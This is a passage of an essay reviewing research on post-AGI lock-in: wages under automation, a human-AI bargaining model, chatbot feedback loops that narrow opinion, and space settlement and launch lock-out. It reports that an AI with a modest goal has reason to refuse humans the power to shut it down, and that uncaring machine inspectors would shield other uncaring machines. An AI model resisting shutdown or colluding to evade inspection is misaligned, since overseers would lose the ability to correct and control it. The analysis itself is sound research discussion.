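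But a small share of a huge economy can still provide a good living. Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because a group of workers could move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. An efficient economy would already have moved them if that raised total output, so their work must be worth at least as much where they are. He acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone needs land or other scarce resources that the machines could also use. He also starts from an economy with no computing, so the argument doesn't rule out a fall from today's wages, which many people earn with the help of computers.

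Korinek and Suh (2024) reach a bleaker result in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing each one needs. If enough tasks always remain too hard for machines, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit to how hard tasks get, machines eventually do all of them. In that case wages rise at first but collapse even before automation is complete, and a fixed supply of minerals makes the collapse worse. Korinek and Suh find that a society could hold wages up by reserving jobs such as priest or judge for humans, or by slowing automation, but it would give up a growing part of its output. Someone would have to keep enforcing those rules, so workers' wages would depend on a political right.

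### Living on a share of the capital

Without useful work to sell, people would need income from property or the government. Suppose a country produces 100 units a year, of which 60 go to workers and 40 to owners of capital. The poorer half of the population earns a fifth of the wages and owns 2% of the capital. After full automation, nearly all income goes to owners of capital. The table leaves out any remaining wages, which is a harsher assumption than Restrepo's model makes.

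| | Output | Wages of the poorer half | Their income from capital | Their total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 12 | 0.8 | 12.8 |
| After, with 5 times the output | 500 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| After, with 10 times the output | 1,000 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| After, with 100 times the output | 10,000 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

The poorer half has the same income as before once output has grown 6.4-fold, although its share of all income has fallen from 12.8% to 2%. A tax of 5% of output, shared equally, would more than double the poorer half's income. Restrepo mentions two options, universal income and treating computing as a public resource, like land.

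The payments needed are therefore small, and the difficulty is making them last. Even if the chance that a government permanently abolishes them is only 0.1% a year, they will probably end within 1,000 years, and the factories could then run exactly as before.

### Groups that lost their function

Some groups have kept income or rights long after their work stopped justifying them. Japan was at peace for more than two centuries under the Tokugawa shoguns, and most samurai never fought, yet they kept collecting hereditary stipends of rice. In 1873 the new government began replacing them as soldiers with conscripts, and three years later it forced them to exchange their stipends for bonds that paid much less. Some samurai rebelled in 1877, and the conscripts defeated them.

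English landowners fared better. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital isn't enough to keep power when an economy changes quickly. His example is the landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. In 1911 the House of Lords lost its veto over most laws. But some of the old families are still extremely rich, so their loss of power was relative.

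Only about a tenth of Qatar's residents are citizens. Foreigners do most of the work, and the citizens live very well on gas revenue without much say in government. In Equatorial Guinea, the ruling family grew rich on oil while most people stayed poor. Neither government needed its citizens' labor for revenue, so the difference had to come from something else, such as the rulers' ties or sense of obligation to their citizens.

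Retired people get large transfers in most rich countries. They vote, younger people love them, and nearly everyone expects to be old one day. Machines would not expect to become human, so they would lack that last reason to support people who no longer work.

All these groups lived in societies that still ran on human labor, and their heirs could take up other work. These cases show that a group can keep its income for centuries after losing its function, but we can't infer from them how long that would last if every human were in the same position.

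### A bargain with machines

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a bargaining model to examine the hope that people and AI will go on needing each other, and that this will keep the relationship good for both. It compares any deal with life before AI, whereas earlier work had mostly compared peace with war, because a peaceful deal can still leave people worse off than they were before AI. Suppose a village catches 100 tons of fish a year until a fleet of trawlers arrives. Without an agreement the village would catch only 40 tons, so it accepts one that guarantees 50. Both sides prefer this to having no agreement, but the village has lost half its original catch.

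In the model, humans and the AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Before AI, humans had all of it. AI makes resources more productive in human hands, so humans now need only part of the stock to be as well off as they were. If resources become three times as productive, they need a third. An AI that doesn't care about humans will agree to a deal that leaves them better off than before only if

(1 − θ) + γ > x

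Here *x* is the share of resources that humans need to match their old standard of living. The AI's independence is θ, and its dependence, 1 − θ, is the fraction of its output it would lose without human labor, institutions and infrastructure. The cost of conflict, γ, is the fraction of its potential output that humans could destroy or block if talks failed. Suppose humans need a third of resources. If the AI's dependence is 30% and its cost of conflict is 10%, the total is 40%, and a deal that gives humans the share they need is possible. If dependence later falls to 15% and the cost of conflict to 5%, the total is only 20%, and no such deal exists.

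The AI's capability doesn't appear in the formula because a more capable AI gains more from human help but can also produce more alone, in the same proportion. Mohseni assumes that capability matters indirectly, as capable machines learn to do without people. A strike that reduced an AI's output by 10% would reduce it by only 0.1% after that output had grown a hundredfold.

Even when a good deal is possible, humans may not get it, because an AI with enough bargaining power can offer them little more than they would have without a deal. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of values for the model's parameters. The AI depended on humans enough for a deal that benefited both sides in 62.3% of them, but an AI that didn't care about humans agreed to one in only 36.8%. These figures depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't probabilities.

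Mohseni's main computed example follows an AI whose independence rises steadily from 10% to 100%. Humans fall below their old standard of living 27% of the way through, when the AI would still lose about two thirds of its output without them. The AI's dependence alone would have allowed a bargain that was good for humans until 63% of the way through. Humans lose out so early because he assumes, without data, that the AI's bargaining power rises quickly at the start. The steps in the example don't correspond to years.

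Once the AI is fully independent of humans and would lose nothing from conflict, only its concern for them can keep them as well off as before. Mohseni measures that concern as the percentage of weight the AI gives to human welfare rather than its own goal. In his example, the weight must be at least 35% if the AI's capability is 1 and at least 98% if it is 100. The exact percentages depend on the units, but they approach 100% in any units if the AI's demand for resources keeps growing with its capability.

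Some people would keep their leverage longer than others. If several groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until none gains anything from the deal. In another computed example, 5% of the population controls the AI's supply of computing. This elite stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence reaches 92%, even if the AI gives human welfare no weight. When the AI's independence is only 50%, the rest of the population stays better off only if the AI gives human welfare a weight of at least 81%. Most of that gap comes from Mohseni's assumption that ordinary people have less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict.

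The result depends on the assumption that human leverage disappears. People might keep finding new tasks that machines can't do, and then the AI's dependence on them would never reach zero. Growth would also help. If AI made resources a hundred times as productive in human hands, humans would need only 1% of them, and a little leverage could be enough to secure that share. But Mohseni points out that an AI that neither cares about humans nor needs them has no reason to leave them even 1%.

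Some very unequal partnerships in biology have lasted. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply much of its energy, descend from bacteria that moved into other cells well over a billion years ago. But Mohseni argues that their hosts still need them, and that one microbe, *Monocercomonoides*, lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do their essential work. Similarly, the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and cars replaced them.

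### Whether machines would take what people have

An AI that doesn't need people may have no other use for what people own, whereas the owners of horses could use the pasture for something else. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) argues for giving AI systems legal freedoms, so that they can pursue their goals openly and have less reason to deceive anyone. Mohseni also credits Barnett with arguing that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them, and that people who care only about consumption need few resources to be satisfied.

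Mohseni accepts much of this. If an AI can get everything it wants without taking anything from humans, they are no worse off than before, even though the two no longer help each other. He also accepts that humans would be much safer if the AI's goal were satiable, meaning that limited resources are enough to achieve it fully. An AI that wants only to run the railways well needs a certain amount of steel and electricity, while one that wants as much computing as possible could always use more land, including farmland. In the parts of his parameter search where the AI was strongest and most independent, the weight people needed it to place on human welfare was typically 98% if it valued its goal more as it became more capable, and 51% if it didn't.

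But people may want the power to correct or shut down an AI, as well as food and comfort. Even an AI with a modest goal has a reason to refuse them that power, since being shut down would stop it from achieving its goal.

Property law could protect people even if the machines did not care about them. Mohseni cites Robin Hanson's argument that a law all parties accept matters more than shared values, and that humans could then live on what they own, as retired people do. Machines with different owners or goals would need secure property and enforceable contracts to trade with one another. If a court canceled every human's title to land, a machine that owned a mine might reasonably expect to lose its title too.

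Courts can make exceptions to property rights, though, and unaffected owners may still feel safe. Between 1887 and 1934, Native American landholdings in the United States fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million, largely because of a law that broke up tribal land. White farmers' titles stayed secure. Property law is most likely to protect humans if machines can't easily separate human claims from their own, for example because people and machines own shares in the same companies.

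Mohseni answers that somebody has to enforce the law after humans have lost their leverage. If other machines enforce it, people depend on those machines' goals. He recommends making binding commitments early, while humans can still halt the development of more independent AI, because later terms would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. A machine-enforced constitution could be such a commitment.

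In a later post, *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett compares AI systems that gain freedom and power with children who grow up. If an AI has the kind of mind that would entitle a person to freedom, he sees no reason to deny it freedom just because it isn't biological. His argument is about what humans owe machines, and it doesn't settle how safe people would be afterwards.

People who aren't needed can still be protected if others care about them. Many societies protect babies and people with severe disabilities, who have little economic power. The number of horses in America collapsed, then partly recovered because people like riding. Machines that cared about people might protect them in the same way. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that it isn't enough for each AI system to do what its developer or user intends, because companies and governments can still compete in ways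 that push people out. For care to protect people once they aren't needed, the machines would also have to care about those who didn't own or command them.

Machines' care for humans would also have to survive competition among the machines. Suppose caring systems leave a tenth of their resources to humans, uncaring ones leave nothing, and each kind grows in proportion to what it keeps. In Mohseni's model, the uncaring systems spread unless penalties take at least a tenth of their resources on average. If inspectors catch half of the uncaring systems and confiscate 10% of the resources of those they catch, the average penalty is 5%, and the uncaring systems take over. If they confiscate 40% instead, the average penalty is 20%, and the uncaring systems die out.

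This changes if the inspectors come from the same population of machines, because uncaring inspectors don't report other uncaring machines. With the 40% penalty, whichever type started in the majority, caring or uncaring, would win. Human inspectors would avoid that problem, but they would have to understand machines far more capable than themselves, and somebody would have to keep giving them the power to punish.

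## How AI could stop public opinion from changing

Even if people kept their votes in a machine-run society, elections would change little once voters' opinions had stopped changing. A ruler could cause this on purpose by designing citizens who approve of him. It could also happen without anyone planning it, through a loop with four steps:

1. A company trains a chatbot on text that people have written, then adjusts it towards the answers that users prefer.
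2. Millions of people ask it questions such as whether zoos are cruel, and some of them move towards its answer.
3. They repeat their new opinions in essays, posts and later chats.
4. The company trains the next chatbot on that text and treats it as fresh evidence of what people think.

This loop can narrow opinion without anyone forbidding disagreement. Whether it does depends on how the chatbot combines many opinions into one answer and on what other information people have.

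### A toy example with two opinions

Suppose 1% of a country thinks zoos should close and everyone else disagrees. The new view is persuasive, so while it is rare, its supporters win enough converts to grow by 10% a year. The country has one chatbot, which its makers retrain every year on users' views, and which always gives the majority opinion. Each year a fraction *w* of the population asks it about zoos and adopts its answer. While the new view is in the minority, its share *m* changes each year by

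0.1 × m × (1 − m) − w × m

| Share who adopt the chatbot's answer each year | What happens to the new view |
|---|---|
| 0% | It wins a majority after about 48 years |
| 4% | It wins a majority after about 96 years |
| 8% | It levels off at 20% |
| 12% | It dies out, halving about every 34 years |

The new view survives only if *w* is below 10% and wins only if *w* is below 5%. If it wins, the next retraining switches the chatbot to the new view, and the old view dies out.

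This narrowing happens because the chatbot gives everyone the majority opinion. If it instead gave each opinion in proportion to how many people held it, it would convert equal numbers in both directions, and the new view would spread as if the chatbot didn't exist. If those proportions were always ten years out of date, even a *w* of 12% would only delay the change, by roughly halving the new view's early growth. A chatbot that repeated each user's own opinion would convert nobody, though it might make users harder for others to persuade.

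*More Is Not More* (2026) cites research showing that training chatbots on human preferences narrows the range of their answers. Even so, chatbots don't simply report the majority view.

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) found a gentler effect in a mathematical model of writing style. Each writer settles on a mixture of their preferred style and the style of a shared AI. If the AI's style has a weight of 80%, the differences between writers shrink to a fifth of what they would otherwise be. Retraining the AI on its users' writing changes the style they move toward, but doesn't shrink those differences further. The differences persist because the model assumes that each writer's preferred style never changes. That is a strong assumption for moral opinions, which people get partly from one another.

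### Counting the same opinion twice

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that the loop can make a whole population permanently confident of something false. In their formal model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number, such as how many jobs a new tax would destroy. Each person keeps collecting their own imperfect evidence and reports their current estimate to the AI, which combines the estimates and sends back the result.

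People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier estimates. They therefore count the same evidence twice, report the result to the AI, and count it again in the next round. With *N* participants including the AI, each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of old opinions by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's estimate, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means accepting the other's stated confidence in full. Everyone eventually reaches the true answer if the number of people multiplied by both weights is 1 or less, and nobody does if it is greater. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the product is 4, so ten trips from the people to the AI and back multiply the weight of the first opinions by about a million. New evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, so it never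 outweighs them.

With 100 people, both weights need only be above 0.1 to cross the threshold. But according to Qiu and colleagues, people tend to give each member of a larger group less weight, so a chatbot with millions of users wouldn't necessarily cross it. The theorem also doesn't predict how wrong people will be. If the tax destroys 1,000 jobs, people who permanently settle on an estimate of 1,001 count as locked in to a false belief.

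Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents, all run by the small language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents started with opinions from Reddit on four subjects, including population decline and a US Supreme Court ruling on campaign spending. In each round they consulted an "authority", run by the same model, that had read and summarized all their opinions. On every subject the agents converged near one end of the range of opinion. On one subject, their average position moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 over 200 rounds.

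Feedback may not have caused all of this. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) found that connected agents usually reach agreement, but that their starting opinions have little effect on what they agree on. The topic and biases from training seem to matter more. Such agents are also poor substitutes for people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared eight language models with people who had read the same arguments, and found only slight agreement between them about when an argument changes someone's mind.

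### Evidence from real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop outside simulations in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in each conversation, arranged them in a tree with related concepts close together, and measured how widely users' concepts were spread across it. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

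On that measure, GPT-4 users' messages became less diverse during the year, while GPT-3.5 users' messages became more diverse. The stronger evidence comes from the dates when the website switched either model to a newer version. At all three switches with enough data, the trend in diversity turned downwards.

Qiu and colleagues then examined the most active 1% of users, allowing for differences in language, date and other factors. All six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall in the main measure was not (p = 0.07). On the two measures with significant falls, each update reduced diversity by about a seventh of the typical unexplained variation between observations. This effect is small, but it could add up over many updates.

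Three dates are too few to rule out other causes. A new version might be better at programming and attract different questions without changing anybody's beliefs. The measure also tracks which subjects people raise, so two users who argued opposite sides of the abortion debate could look identical. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why diversity fell, and they propose randomized experiments, perhaps with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users. Until somebody runs one, the WildChat results are weak evidence that the range of subjects people discuss has narrowed, and weaker evidence that their beliefs have.

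### Personal assistants and changing norms

An assistant that learns only its own user's values wouldn't push everyone towards one opinion, but it might hold each user back. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of this at Google DeepMind. It follows three sets of values for each person:

- **E** is the set of values that would work best in current conditions. It changes with technology and society, sometimes gradually and sometimes suddenly.
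- **V** is the set of values the person holds.
- **M** is the assistant's record of the person's values.

At each step, *M* moves a fraction λ of the way towards *V*. The person moves a fraction *w* of the way towards *E* by learning from experience, and a fraction α of the way towards *M* by using the assistant. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but here it measures how strongly the assistant pulls people towards its record of them. The full model adds the influence of friends and some random exploration.

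If conditions change at a steady speed, people's values end up a fixed number of steps behind:

lag = (α + λ) / (λ × w)

With the standard settings (α = λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05), the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 for someone without an assistant. Raising α to 0.5 increases the lag to 120 steps. If the assistant also updates its record five times as fast, the lag returns to 40.

In this basic version, the assistant delays change without stopping it. Tomašev and colleagues describe one strongly influenced population as trapped after a sudden shock, but that simulation lasted only 150 steps. They also prove that the model always settles once conditions stop changing. With α at 0.5 and the other standard settings, people would close half the remaining gap about every 90 steps.

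Laws and customs can add to the delay. If institutions follow public opinion as quickly as people learn from experience, society as a whole changes at half the speed that outside events alone would produce, even without assistants. The fraction falls to a third with the standard assistant and to a seventh with α at 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation".

Two extensions of the model come closer to permanent lock-in. In one, people learn about the world through the assistant, which filters what they see according to its record of their values. If it filters 90% of what they learn, the lag grows from the standard 40 steps to 490. If it filters everything, their values stop changing.

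In the other case, developers build the same fixed values into every assistant. Suppose two groups live in conditions that suit values of +1 and −1, and the developers choose 0. If each assistant gives the developers' values as much weight as its user's, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5 under the standard settings. They stay there as long as the developers' values stay the same.

Tomašev and colleagues propose *adaptive* alignment as a remedy, in which the assistant's pull on its user weakens whenever the user's values fall far behind current conditions. In their simulation, this wasn't enough by itself, because the assistant's record stayed near the old values and later pulled the user back toward them. It worked better when the assistant also updated its record faster.

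The developers of a real assistant would have to decide how it measures whether a value suits current conditions. This could give them a great deal of influence over which values people abandon. The model also treats every change in conditions as something people should catch up with, even if the change is towards persecuting a minority. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that attachment to older values could sometimes protect people.

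### Learning from past moral change

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to build AI that keeps up with moral change. The researchers trained 18 language models on texts from the 13th to the 21st century, two for each century, to stand in for the people of the time. They set AI systems three tasks: to follow values as they changed, to predict later values, and to interact with the simulated people without holding back their moral progress.

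Extending the latest trend in values usually did worse than following current values or using a more elaborate forecast. The team called the results exploratory, and its historical models reflected the values of their periods poorly. The prediction task also rewards a system for matching the values of later centuries, whatever they were, so it doesn't test whether a change in values was an improvement.

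Later work has paid more attention to how AI changes the values it is meant to follow. *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, which has the same lead author, looked for that influence in real conversations, and the DeepMind model represents it in equations. Tomašev and colleagues also cite Kanwal and Tran, who proposed in 2026 that a central part of alignment should be governing how AI shapes people's preferences over time. The DeepMind remedy has so far worked only in simulations.

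### Faster change and rival chatbots

AI can also change minds quickly. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In another, GPT-4 was given basic demographic information about the people it was trying to persuade and was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. A persuasive chatbot that favored a new moral view could spread it within a few years. But if everyone used the same chatbot, opinion might shift quickly and then settle on the new view, as it does in the toy example when the chatbot changes sides.

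Rival chatbots would make a single consensus less likely. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, describe an earlier experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude. To see what such sorting might do, they trained two copies of the same language model on simulated feedback, with 90% of it coming from Democrats for one copy and 90% from Republicans for the other.

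The copies then gave different answers to 12% to 41% of new questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the language model. With weaker training, the figure was only 3% to 4% for the two language models the team tested. Some of the differences may be random, because the team didn't train pairs of copies on identical feedback for comparison.

Companies could limit this divergence by pooling feedback from all their users. In a small follow-up experiment, full pooling reduced the share of different answers from 32% to 4%. But pooling would bring back the conditions for a single shared loop.

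Mixed groups of people and AI may preserve more variety than AI alone. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups of AI agents revising stories lost diversity, while mixed groups kept a better balance between creativity and diversity.

Public opinion can stop changing even when groups disagree. If each party's chatbot confirmed what its members already thought, a country could stay evenly divided for decades, with hardly anyone changing their mind.

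### How long it could last without enforcement

If chatbots kept only their current users from changing their opinions, most of the effect would disappear within a lifetime, as a new generation formed its own opinions. The DeepMind model has no births or deaths, and Tomašev and colleagues say it is reasonable only within a single generation. To last longer, the effect would have to pass to children who learned from AI trained on their parents' opinions.

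Something similar has happened with books. The Greek physician Galen wrote in the second century, and European doctors still learned anatomy from his works in the sixteenth. Students who trusted his books went on to teach from them. In 1543, Andreas Vesalius published the results of his own dissections, which showed that Galen had often described animals instead of people. A mistaken consensus can therefore last more than a thousand years with little enforcement, but anyone who checks it could still expose the error.

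If each 30-year generation has a 5% chance of breaking with the consensus, the consensus has an 18% chance of lasting 1,000 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk would have to be about 1 in 48,000 per generation. A risk that low seems very unlikely if nobody suppresses dissent, since an opinion that has died out can return whenever someone thinks of it again.

Events can also break the loop. In the toy example, the new view about zoos dies out if 12% of people adopt the chatbot's answer each year. But if a scandal raised the view's early growth through persuasion from 10% to 30% a year while someone still held it, the view would win a majority.

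Unplanned lock-in could last much longer if it happened while people were writing a constitution for machines to enforce. A 50-year pause in moral change would be brief by itself, but machines might keep enforcing the opinions of those 50 years long after people had changed their minds.

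## Space settlement and the physical limits

Even a constitution that machines enforced perfectly could not last forever if the machines stayed on Earth. The Sun grows about 10% brighter every billion years. Finnveden and colleagues cite predictions that plants and animals will die out in one to two billion years, and that the Sun will consume the Earth in seven or eight billion. Machines could outlast the plants, but the oceans would eventually boil away and leave the surface too hot for most machinery. A sunshade in space could postpone this, but to cancel a 10% rise in sunlight it would have to cover more than 10 million square kilometers, about the area of Europe. A society that wanted to last much beyond a billion years would therefore need a large space industry, even if it intended to stay on Earth.

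Settlements on other worlds would protect a society from anything that can destroy only one planet, as 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* points out. Suppose each settlement has a one-in-a-million chance of being destroyed each year, and the surviving settlements need 1,000 years to rebuild a lost one. A society with one settlement would last a million years on average, one with two would last about 500 million, and one with three about 300 billion. These figures assume that the settlements fail independently, which they might not do if they all ran the same software.

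Distance also makes it harder for settlements to agree. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* cites Kevin Kohler's observation that past empires held together with message delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia. A message to the nearest star would take more than four years. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a society interested only in survival could stay within a few neighboring solar systems. They think a society that spread much farther could also keep its values if every expedition left with stable values.

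### A dispute across 3,000 light-years

Suppose two colonies 3,000 light-years apart share a constitution that forbids creating a mind that suffers. Judges in the first colony conclude that certain factory-control programs suffer. They ban the programs and send their reasons to the second colony, which receives them 3,000 years later. By then the second colony's whole economy runs on such programs, and its judges decided long ago that the programs feel nothing. Their reply takes another 3,000 years, so the first colony waits 6,000 years for an answer.

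Finnveden and colleagues propose that the colonies could set out with identical, perfectly preserved rules for settling their disputes. For example, each could store an unaltered copy of the same judge and promise to obey its verdict. Neither colony would need to wait for the other's permission, because identical judges who heard identical evidence should reach the same verdict.

But the two judges wouldn't hear the same evidence, since each colony's news of the other would be 3,000 years old. The colonies could agree to consider only evidence sent before a certain date, but they would have to wait 3,000 years for each other's to arrive. Storing the rules also wouldn't ensure that anyone followed them. If officials in the second colony no longer cared about the constitution, they could leave the judge switched off, and the first colony wouldn't find out for 3,000 years.

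### What it would take to reach the galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilization could send probes to every galaxy still within reach. In their scenario, robots take the planet Mercury apart and build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun. The swarm powers electromagnetic launchers that fire the probes. Each probe brakes at its destination, copies itself from local material and sends the copies on to other stars. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that probes could reach about 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light and about 4 billion at 99% of it. One probe per galaxy would be enough if all of them survived, but collisions with dust would make spares necessary, especially at the highest speed. The title refers to the roughly six hours the Sun would take to supply the energy for the launches.

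A similar calculation for our own galaxy shows why the energy needed is so small. Accelerating one kilogram to half the speed of light takes 1.4 × 10^16 joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 joules every second, enough for 27 billion such launches. A probe also needs fuel to stop, however. If it travels at speed *v* and its rocket exhaust at speed *u*, with *c* the speed of light, then

mass at launch / mass on arrival = exp[(c/u) × artanh(v/c)]

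With exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light, each kilogram delivered requires 243 kg at launch. Sending one kilogram to each of the Milky Way's roughly 200 billion stars would take about as much energy as the Sun emits in half an hour, if the launchers wasted none. At 99% of the speed of light, the same rocket would need about 300 billion kg at launch per kilogram delivered, so the fastest probes would need antimatter or some other way to brake.

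The probe itself is the more doubtful assumption. Armstrong and Sandberg considered self-copying machines as light as 30 grams. NASA's design for a lunar factory weighed 100 tons, more than three million times as much, and nobody has built either. The probe would have to make all its own parts from whatever it found. If it travelled to the nearest large galaxy at half the speed of light, it would have to do this after a journey of five million years.

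### Whether the first owners could keep their stars

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that widespread settlement could make the first division of the stars permanent. This depends on defense dominance, which means that holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it. The first owners of star systems could then keep them indefinitely. Some might sell or give theirs away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first.

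The rule for the first division of space would therefore matter a great deal. Under "finders keepers", the groups with the most power when settlement began would keep that power. An auction would favor whoever was richest at the time. MacAskill adds that even a carefully designed procedure could be misguided, and its mistakes would last too.

Distance is the main reason to expect defense dominance. Invaders have to bring their weapons across light-years of space, while defenders can draw on the energy of a whole star. But MacAskill acknowledges that castles and trenches also favored defenders until attackers found better methods. His argument depends on defense staying easier than attack all the way to technological maturity.

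High speed could remove much of the defenders' advantage. If a fleet leaves a star five light-years away at half the speed of light, the defenders see it leave five years before it arrives. At 99% of the speed of light, they get 18 days of warning. A one-kilogram pellet at that speed carries as much energy as a 130-megaton bomb, more than twice the largest ever tested.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argued in *Dark Skies* (2020) that space expansion would make war more destructive. Anyone who can steer an asteroid away from a planet, for instance, can also steer one into it.

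The philosopher Émile Torres argues in the Nautilus article *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* that no government could keep the peace across the distances between space colonies. A state maintains order only if its police and courts respond in time, and nobody would rely on police who came three weeks after a robbery. Torres has also argued that colonies without a common government would have reason to fear one another and might strike first. Deterrence would be difficult because a colony might not know who had attacked it.

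Deudney and Torres make a stronger case that attackers could destroy a settlement than that they could capture one. A pellet can wreck a planet, but the attacker doesn't gain a working colony, and defenders with factories on thousands of asteroids could survive many hits. MacAskill's conclusion requires only that star systems be hard to capture. But an attacker who could destroy everything in a system might settle it afterwards, and nobody knows enough about the weapons that mature technology would allow to rule that out.

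### The same enforcer at every star

Secure borders would also fail to prevent some dangers. Forethought's article on nightwatchmen lists three: colonies could waste resources in a race for unclaimed territory, one colony could create astronomical suffering within its own borders, or a reckless civilization could destroy all the others. The last might happen through vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy all matter in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. The article cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that someone with mature technology could trigger it deliberately.

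The more colonies there are, the more likely it is that one of them will attack the others. With 100 billion settled star systems, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of going rogue, one would do so every ten years on average. Punishment would come too late, since even civilizations in nearby galaxies might take millions of years to learn of an attack and prepare a response.

The article therefore proposes that every probe carry an AI "nightwatchman" with overwhelming power over the colony that the probe founds. The nightwatchman would enforce a short universal code and otherwise let the inhabitants govern themselves. No probe could leave the colony without another nightwatchman on board. Colonists could also ask their nightwatchman to enforce contracts with distant traders, whose cheating might otherwise go undetected for two million years.

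If all the nightwatchmen were identical, a single bug could endanger every colony. Different designs would reduce that risk but make it more likely that at least one was faulty, and one faulty design might be enough to endanger them all if a rogue colony could destroy the rest. The article says that the scheme would lock in its code, and its writers would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the machines would enforce nothing else. Those guarantees would have to hold even as the machines kept learning.

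The scheme could also delay settlement while people agreed on the code. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) describes Bostrom's argument that every second of delay wastes an astronomical opportunity, because more people could live worthwhile lives in space than on Earth. The argument assumes impartial utilitarianism and little discounting of future lives. But Ord has estimated that the expansion of the universe puts about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of reach each year, so a delay of a million years would lose only about 0.02% of them.

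### Control of the route off the Earth

In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) examined whether the first country to build a large space industry could keep others out of space. It might do this without force, by filling the most useful orbits with data centers and claiming the best sites on the Moon. They estimate that this "soft lock-out" would add only $49 billion to $73 billion to a rival's costs, or 5% to 7% of a roughly $1 trillion program.

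"Hard lock-out" would use satellites armed with interceptors to destroy rivals' rockets as they left Earth. A system sized for today's fixed launch sites would cost about $150 billion to $390 billion to set up, or $600 billion to $1.6 trillion over 20 years. The United States could afford that, since it is already pursuing Golden Dome, a missile defense system with similar capabilities, at an estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

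A leader that kept its rivals out of space could expand where they couldn't. Certain orbits offer five to seven times as much usable solar energy per square meter as the ground does, and waste heat will eventually limit industry on Earth. If the lock-out lasted long enough, the leader's space industry could outgrow the rest of the world.

If a leading country tried to block their launches, rivals could launch many rockets at once, shoot down its interceptors or threaten war. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), a podcast with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson, adds jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on the leader's own launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to block launches but refrain from using it.

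Past missile defenses give some reason to doubt that a lock-out would work. According to War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, the United States has spent more than $500 billion on them over seven decades without showing that any could stop even one long-range missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack. A large rocket on a known launch pad is an easier target than a missile surrounded by decoys, so this record doesn't show that a lock-out would fail. But if the leader can't stop nuclear missiles, shooting down a nuclear power's rockets is very dangerous.

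The country that launches the most rockets might still win a long contest. Gilbert, Bazilian and Matisek (2026), in *The myth of the space Pearl Harbor*, argue that the United States should prepare for a war of attrition in space, in which the ability to keep launching matters more than a first strike. Such a war would favor the United States if SpaceX's Starship gave it around 99% of the world's launch capacity, a possibility Parrack and Davidson discuss.

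Stone and colleagues give about a 5% chance that a lock-out would let the leader dominate everyone else without effective opposition. They give about an 85% chance that the leader would have a large lead, to which the lock-out added only a little, and that a well-resourced rival could still recover. In the remaining 10%, power in space would reflect power on Earth. A reader of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* was more worried, and thought whoever started the first Dyson swarm would have a high chance of a decisive advantage. These are all judgments about weapons and industries that don't exist yet. But if the 5% case came true, one government could decide how to divide the stars, and defense dominance might make its decision permanent.

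### Meeting aliens

Finnveden and colleagues regard alien civilizations as the most likely source of disruption to an otherwise locked-in society over billions of years. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson and colleagues estimated when civilizations might meet. Many stars will burn for trillions of years, so a civilization that appears after only 13.8 billion years looks surprisingly early. Hanson and colleagues explain this by supposing that "loud" civilizations, which expand fast and visibly change whatever they occupy, will soon fill the universe and leave no room for later ones.

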